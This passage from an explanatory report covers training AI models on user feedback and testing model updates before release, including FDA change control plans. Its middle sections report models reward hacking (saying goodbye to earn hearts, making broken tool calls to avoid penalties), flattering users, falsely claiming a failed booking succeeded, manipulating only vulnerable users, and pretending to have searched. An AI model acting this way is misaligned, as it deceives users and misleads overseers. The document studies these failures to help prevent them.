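The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare problems. If a fault affects one conversation in 5,000, a sample of 100,000 contains only about 20 examples, and a minimum of 50 would remove them. A sample of a million would contain about 200. The published analyses also exclude business customers, so they can't reveal a fault that mainly affects companies. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the 94% figure is probably optimistic. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because its developers found such guarantees hard to apply to written descriptions. A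 group labelled "debugging code" shows what people wanted, but somebody still has to check whether the answers worked.

### Does feedback make the answers better?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more when its training data take account of users' complaints. They took 20,000 conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied and had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write two sets of new answers. For one set they gave it only the original request, and for the other they also gave it the first answer and the complaint. As a further baseline, they had it answer 20,000 random requests. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each of the three sets and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the results for WildChat data. Higher scores are better.

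| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with answers that use the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral improved greatly with every kind of data, but most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model. Using the complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. Errors in finding the complaints may also have contributed. Compared with hand-labelled conversations, the automatic labels identified only 36% of the messages with feedback, and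 39% of the messages they marked as feedback contained none.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is useful and the evaluations are at fault. They first removed about half of the complaints because they reflected one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Then they asked two models to improve 1,000 real answers, both with and without seeing the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

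When another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions without seeing the complaint, it often preferred the version written without the feedback. When only the version written with the feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 34% of the time for Gemini's answers and 54% for Qwen's. A developer who relied on this judge could wrongly conclude that the feedback hadn't helped.

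The fix rates are less certain than they look, because a model also judged whether each problem was fixed. Its verdicts agreed poorly with a person's on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect) but well on artificial errors (0.81). On the artificial errors, feedback raised the fix rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. The study only rewrote answers and did not train a model. A complaint can be very useful for repairing one answer but of little use for answering someone else's question, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

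Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, using a judge that was given each user's earlier conversations. With a summary of the user's preferences in the prompt, the untrained model won 31.3% of comparisons. Training it on answers rewritten from scratch raised this to 47.3%, and training it on answers rewritten using the users' feedback raised it to 54.9%. The feedback accounts for about eight of the 24 percentage points gained. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 73% of the time.

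These gains depended on a filter that removed low-quality examples, including rewritten answers that a reward model scored below the originals. Without the filter, training improved the result by only 2.5 points. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten. A developer who wants to learn from complaints therefore needs many users and a reliable way to decide which complaints to ignore.

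### Training on reactions in live products

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the share of hearts in live tests. They then trained the chatbot with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each resulting version answered at least a million live prompts.

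| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The smaller increase could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The model became more cheerful and asked half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye itself, sometimes in every message to a user who had not finished. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

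Code gives a more practical signal, because programmers have to live with what they accept. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the next change as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to train it to stay quiet when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

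0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, since reactions to an old version reveal little about what the new one would do. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours, from more than 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. For example, if they used to accept 250 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 253 of 790 and reject 537 instead of 750.

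Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects, and produced a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%. The company gives no margins of uncertainty for either product's results.

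Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, but this doesn't protect against tricks that users like.

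### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that pleased people at first. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

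OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights on the main reward and predicted ratings can change which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

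| Weight on ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

At a weight of 0.2, training still favours the frank answer. Above some weight between 0.2 and 0.3, every round of training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the update's release, results from offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests OpenAI required measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

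The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included the same kind of ratings that the new reward had trained the model to get. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' immediate approval or on tests written for other problems.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew from the reactions that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

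OpenAI then announced several changes. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the A/B results are good. Hands-on testing gets more weight, the release process includes sycophancy tests, and some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback. The company also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

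### Models that learned whom to manipulate

GPT-4o flattered users in general, so people complained within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on ratings can produce behavior that is much harder to notice. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make the best-rated answers more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

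At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In conversations that resembled therapy, they wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them. In another task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

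Not everyone seeking help would reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. They also gave the model a short description of each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the others suitable advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

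On standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored almost the same as before training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour from user ratings.

The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Another language model supplied the ratings, following the researchers' instructions, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The results show what a model can learn in training if some users reward harmful answers and it can recognise those users, but not how many such users exist.

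### Why good ratings can hide harm

In all these cases, the developer couldn't observe the benefit it wanted, so it rewarded something that happens soon after an answer appears. This can work because the two usually occur together. But training also reinforces answers that win approval without providing the benefit, such as a goodbye that gets a heart or a lie about a booking that gets a thumbs-up.

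Suppose that 98% of users approve of 70% of frank answers and 40% of harmful ones, while the other 2% approve of 30% of frank answers and 90% of harmful ones. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by targeting only the second group with harmful answers.

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 30% = 69.2% |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 90% = 41.0% |
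| Harmful only with the 2% | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4% |

The model gets the highest reward by harming only the people who will approve of it, and an A/B test would show this as an improvement of 1.2 points. OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

Some evidence suggests that users don't push models towards more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, and some of these used a version that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

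Ordinary sycophantic advice also did not drive people to extremes. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people who began on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. With the more sycophantic version, this convergence almost disappeared.

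These results make it less likely that the average user is in danger, or that customers want more flattery. They are less relevant to someone who asks for support with a harmful plan, because the tasks were standard economic decisions and an average over 1,500 people can't show what happens to a few. They also don't contradict OpenAI's A/B test, since people may have liked other parts of that update.

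### Remedies and later measurements

The simplest remedy is to limit how much ratings count. At Meta, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 produced a third of the increase with no visible reward hacking, though helpfulness still fell a little. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when an answer is already helpful, but they haven't tested this.

A developer can also choose a signal that is harder to improve without making the model more useful. GitHub first trained its coding assistant, Copilot, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, and found that this could favour short, simple ones. It now also counts how many characters programmers accept and then keep, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% improvement on this measure. Keeping code for a week is better evidence that it is useful than accepting it, but it doesn't show that the code is secure, since programmers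 can keep insecure code for years.

Safety measures during training have a mixed record. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data in one test. The model still behaved harmfully, but its scores on safety benchmarks improved, which could falsely reassure a developer. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about errors and began talking users out of their trips instead.

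Another approach uses conversations to find a problem without basing the reward on users' approval. Anthropic looked at a million conversations from March and April 2026 to see how people ask Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude gave way and created synthetic training examples based on them. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

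OpenAI has also reported large reductions in sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 on fixed prompts, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes a router that decides which model answers a question. OpenAI still learns from its users by training this router on their preferences and their switches between models, but it also trains the router on measured correctness.

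Measurements across companies are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including some of the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured average sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models at 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the newest was no better than the oldest. These studies define sycophancy differently from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have mostly worked on stopping models from praising bad ideas, but a model can stop doing that and still favour arguments for what the user already believes.

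None of these averages would reveal a model that misbehaves with 2% of its users. OpenAI now combines live measurements, which show how common a problem is, with offline tests built from long, difficult conversations that are close to the worst case. A more direct check is to send the model the same request twice, changing only the description of the user. Williams and colleagues did this with their trained model, which gave harmful encouragement to the user described as dependent and sound advice to the one described as independent.

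## Testing and releasing the updated model

A physician at the invented hospital found that about 10% of the scores were clearly too high or too low, so the current model is right for roughly 9,000 of each month's 10,000 patients. The developer now offers a version that is right for 9,300. The hospital could still end up with more mistakes, because the ward teams have learned where the old version fails and may not catch the new version's errors.

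Suppose the old version makes 1,000 errors a month, all on kinds of patient the nurses have learned to double-check, and the nurses catch 900 of them, leaving 100 uncaught. The new version corrects 700 of those errors but gets 400 other patients wrong, and nobody thinks to double-check those. If the nurses catch 270 of the 300 remaining familiar errors and none of the new ones, 430 errors go uncaught. To do as well as before, they would have to catch 330 of the 400 new errors without knowing which patients to double-check.

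### Compatibility with what users have learned

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of this problem. The compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. Here the new version gets 400 of the 9,000 wrong, so the score is

8,600 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 95.6%

The 400 cases are regressions. Accuracy doesn't show how many there are. A version that is right for 9,300 patients could have a compatibility anywhere from 92.2%, if all 700 of its errors are new, to 100%, if none are.

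In one experiment, people played a game in which they judged whether items were defective and could accept or ignore an AI's advice. They learned from experience which items the AI got wrong. An update that made the AI more accurate could lower the team's performance if the new version made mistakes on different items. Players found out at once whether they had been right, but nurses often wait days, so they probably take longer to learn a new version's weaknesses.

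Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose to penalise new errors during training:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right

With λ at 1, an old error that remains counts as 1 and a new error counts as 2. The developer's new version therefore has a total penalty of 300 + 2 × 400 = 1,100. A more cautious version that corrects only 300 old errors and adds 100 new ones has a penalty of 700 + 2 × 100 = 900. Training would favour the cautious version, although it is right for only 9,200 patients. With the same nurses, 170 errors would go uncaught. That is far fewer than the 430 with the developer's version but still more than the original 100, so the hospital should also tell the nurses where the new errors are.

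Distillation is a similar method, in which the developer trains the new model to reproduce the old one's probabilities on cases the old one got right. Some regressions arise by chance, because networks trained from different random starting values make partly different errors. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes much of this variation, but each prediction then takes several times as much computing.

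Because a language model's answers to the same request can vary, the hospital could run each test request 20 times on both versions and investigate if, for example, the number of acceptable letters falls from 19 to 12. A developer can train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to bring the new version's answers closer to the old one's on tasks the old one did well. A hospital that only rents the model can change the prompt, and may also need to delete instructions it wrote to compensate for the old version's faults.

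The score treats all regressions alike, although missing a patient in septic shock is much worse than raising a false alarm, so a physician should read the cases. The physician needs to look only at patients whose scores differ between the two versions, because an unchanged score can't be a regression.

### Testing before anyone relies on the new version

The hospital can find many problems before the new version affects a patient.

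| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests built from reported failures | Whether known faults are gone | How often other faults occur |
| Replay of past traffic | How output changes on ordinary cases | How people will respond |
| Shadow running, with the output hidden | Whether the version works with live data | Whether its advice helps |
| Release to a small share of users | How people act on the output, and any large harm | Small or rare harms |
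| Full release | Performance for everybody | What would have happened with the old version |
| Rollback to the old version | Whether the problem goes away | How to undo decisions people have already made |

The first step uses tests built from the hospital's reports. One test raises a patient's respiratory rate from 28 to 34 and checks that the score doesn't fall. Another generates 20 discharge letters for the patient whose blood thinner the ward had stopped. The hospital should withhold some reported cases from the developer, because if the developer trains on all of them, the new version may pass the tests without handling similar patients any better.

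Tests built from prompts that caused trouble in the past are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares such tests with replaying ordinary conversations as ways to forecast the behaviour of new OpenAI models. In 13 comparisons where the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change seven times, about as often as guessing would, while replay predicted it 12 times.

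For the replay, the researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of fault, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

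The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer to the real rates than the previous model's rates were for 11 of the 20 faults, but they were no better on average. They were closer for eight of the 11 faults whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers finalized these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had improved their method after the model's release.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors occurred because the test setup differed from the live system, rather than because users had begun to ask different things. With an exact copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Replay would also have revealed calculator hacking before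 the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but the researchers established this only afterwards.

Another advantage of replay over written tests is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to change its behaviour during a replay.

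Replay is harder for an agent that edits files or sends messages, because a new version could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

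A replay will usually miss very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead, but their forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts from WildChat, a public dataset, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data.

The hospital can run the new version on the last three months of admissions, because its log contains the inputs exactly as the old version received them. It should look closely at which patients gain or lose a flag. Since the hospital always flags 1,000 patients, a version that flags 80 new patients a month must drop 80 others.

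The hospital can then run the new version alongside the old one. Both score every patient, but the ward teams see only the old version's scores. This would reveal problems that a replay of past data could miss, such as a missing data feed or a server that is too slow. The hospital should decide beforehand who will step in if a hidden score suggests that a patient is in immediate danger.

Comparing the accuracy of the two versions at this stage can mislead. Suppose that the 80 patients flagged only by the new version and the 80 flagged only by the old one have the same 30% risk of deteriorating. The new version's flags are hidden, so nobody acts on them and 24 of its 80 patients deteriorate. Ward teams treat the old version's 80 patients early, which halves their risk, so only 12 deteriorate. The new version looks twice as precise, although it is no better at finding patients at risk. A replay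 of old records has the same bias. A physician who reads both sets of cases without knowing which version flagged them can make a fairer comparison.

### Releasing it to a few wards

The hospital next gives the new version to wards that handle about a tenth of its admissions. It should release the version by ward rather than by patient, because nurses who saw scores from both versions would struggle to learn how either behaves. It should also choose the wards at random, since wards that volunteer may be unusually careful.

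The other wards keep the old version for comparison. Comparing this month with last month would be less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next.

How many patients the hospital needs depends on the harm it wants to detect. With the old version, 3.5% of patients deteriorate. For an 80% chance of detecting a higher rate at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients who need the new version is

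n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ 9] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.035 and p₂ is the rate with the new version. We divide by 9 because nine times as many patients remain on the old version.

| Rate with the new version | Patients needed | Time at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 440 | Two weeks |
| 5% | 1,800 | Eight weeks |
| 4% | 13,200 | 13 months |

A small release can therefore reveal a large harm quickly, but not a modest one. If the rate rose from 3.5% to 4%, 50 more patients would deteriorate each month after full release. If the hospital instead gave the new version to half its patients, it could detect that rise in four and a half months, with 22,600 patients in each group. However, about 113 additional patients would deteriorate during that test, compared with 66 during the slower one.

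The real numbers would be higher, because patients on one ward share staff, so their outcomes are not independent. The hospital can't wait a year for every update, so it should also watch measures that respond sooner, such as how often nurses override the scores. If it checks the results every day, it needs a sequential test.

Before the release begins, the hospital should write down what would make it stop the release. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends stopping and rollback rules for updates to medical AI, and staged release where appropriate. For example, the hospital could stop if two physicians agree that the new version missed a patient in septic shock whom the old version would have flagged.

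The hospital can roll back an update only if the old version still runs, so it must keep that version's data-processing code and settings as well as the model, and should practise the switch. OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which would be far too long on a ward. After a rollback, the hospital must also score current patients again with the old version and restore any precautions that version needed. For example, if it was unreliable for dialysis patients, ward teams must once again avoid relying on its low scores for them.

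Full release can still reveal rare problems, so monitoring continues. The hospital should compare the results with what the replay and the small release led it to expect, and keep the old version ready for several months.

### Agreeing updates with the FDA in advance

The deterioration model's developer may also need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future updates in one application and release them later without applying again. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

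The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It is not binding, but it sets out the three parts that the agency expects:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update.
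- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier edition of the guidance, recommends that makers test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. If each update were tested only against the previous version and allowed to lose two points of sensitivity, five updates could lose ten. The plan should also commit the maker to recording any update that fails its tests and not releasing it, unless the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan.

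The FDA wants the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, all within the device's intended use. The hospital's developer could plan to retrain the model every year on newer data of the same kind, or to accept data from new brands of bedside monitor. The plan probably wouldn't cover an entirely new kind of prediction.

One published example is Fibresolve, a program that helps identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Its first version used only CT scans. The second also uses age, sex and a breathing measurement, and falls back on the first when these are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%.

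These percentages imply that the old version was right for 222 patients and the new one for 228. The two disagreed on ten, so the update must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. The new version was therefore right for 220 of the 222 patients the old one got right, a compatibility of 99.1%. Including the old model in the new version probably helped. The gain in accuracy could be chance, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time if neither version were better.

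The plan required evidence that sensitivity had not dropped by more than ten points. That is a loose limit, because a ten-point drop would mean detecting almost a quarter fewer patients than the old version did. The actual 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 1.2 points. Staff of IMVARIA, which makes the program, co-wrote the paper.

Few makers have such plans, though researchers disagree about how few. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among 168 devices from 2024, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 in radiology from 2025. Those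 two counts add up to 50, more than the 43 found for all three years, so the studies must have used different definitions or contain errors. The radiology review found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for nine of 34 devices.

The main argument for the plans is that they speed up updates. A developer that has already agreed with the FDA on how to retrain and test its model can correct a decline in accuracy without waiting for another review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without such plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients.

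The main objection is that a maker can include only changes it foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI. When the model went on sale, for example, nobody knew about the fault behind the nurse's observation about respiratory rates, so a plan for routine retraining might not cover the constraint that corrects it.

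The FDA doesn't intend to review again whether updates made under a plan were adequate. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. According to *AEGIS*, a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database can't capture it. A hospital that buys a device with a plan should therefore ask the maker for its test results and keep its own monitoring. On balance, the plans suit routine retraining better than repairs to unexpected faults.

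Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Telling the people who reported the fault

In its 2024 text, the FDA asks makers to explain how they will tell users about changes in performance and known problems that an update has corrected. In practice, this information may not reach a nurse. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study described how the maker would notify users. Of those plans, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes, and many used more than one method.

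The hospital should tell the dialysis nurses directly which version is now on their ward, that it receives the blood test that used to be missing, which errors remain, and whether the instruction not to rely on low scores still applies. A general announcement that the model has improved could lead them to stop double-checking patients who still need it.

A few weeks later, the hospital should ask the same nurses whether they still see the problem. A lack of complaints wouldn't show that it is fixed, so two physicians should also repeat the original check on 100 randomly chosen dialysis patients. They found 40 errors the first time, and the blood test was missing in 31 of those cases. If the missing test caused all 31, about nine errors should remain. Ten errors would fit that explanation, but 25 would suggest that the data feed still fails some of the time.

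The nurse who noticed that scores fell as breathing sped up may be harder to satisfy, because the new version's score stays the same instead of rising. If the nurse objects, the hospital should record the fault as only partly corrected and send the objection to the developer.
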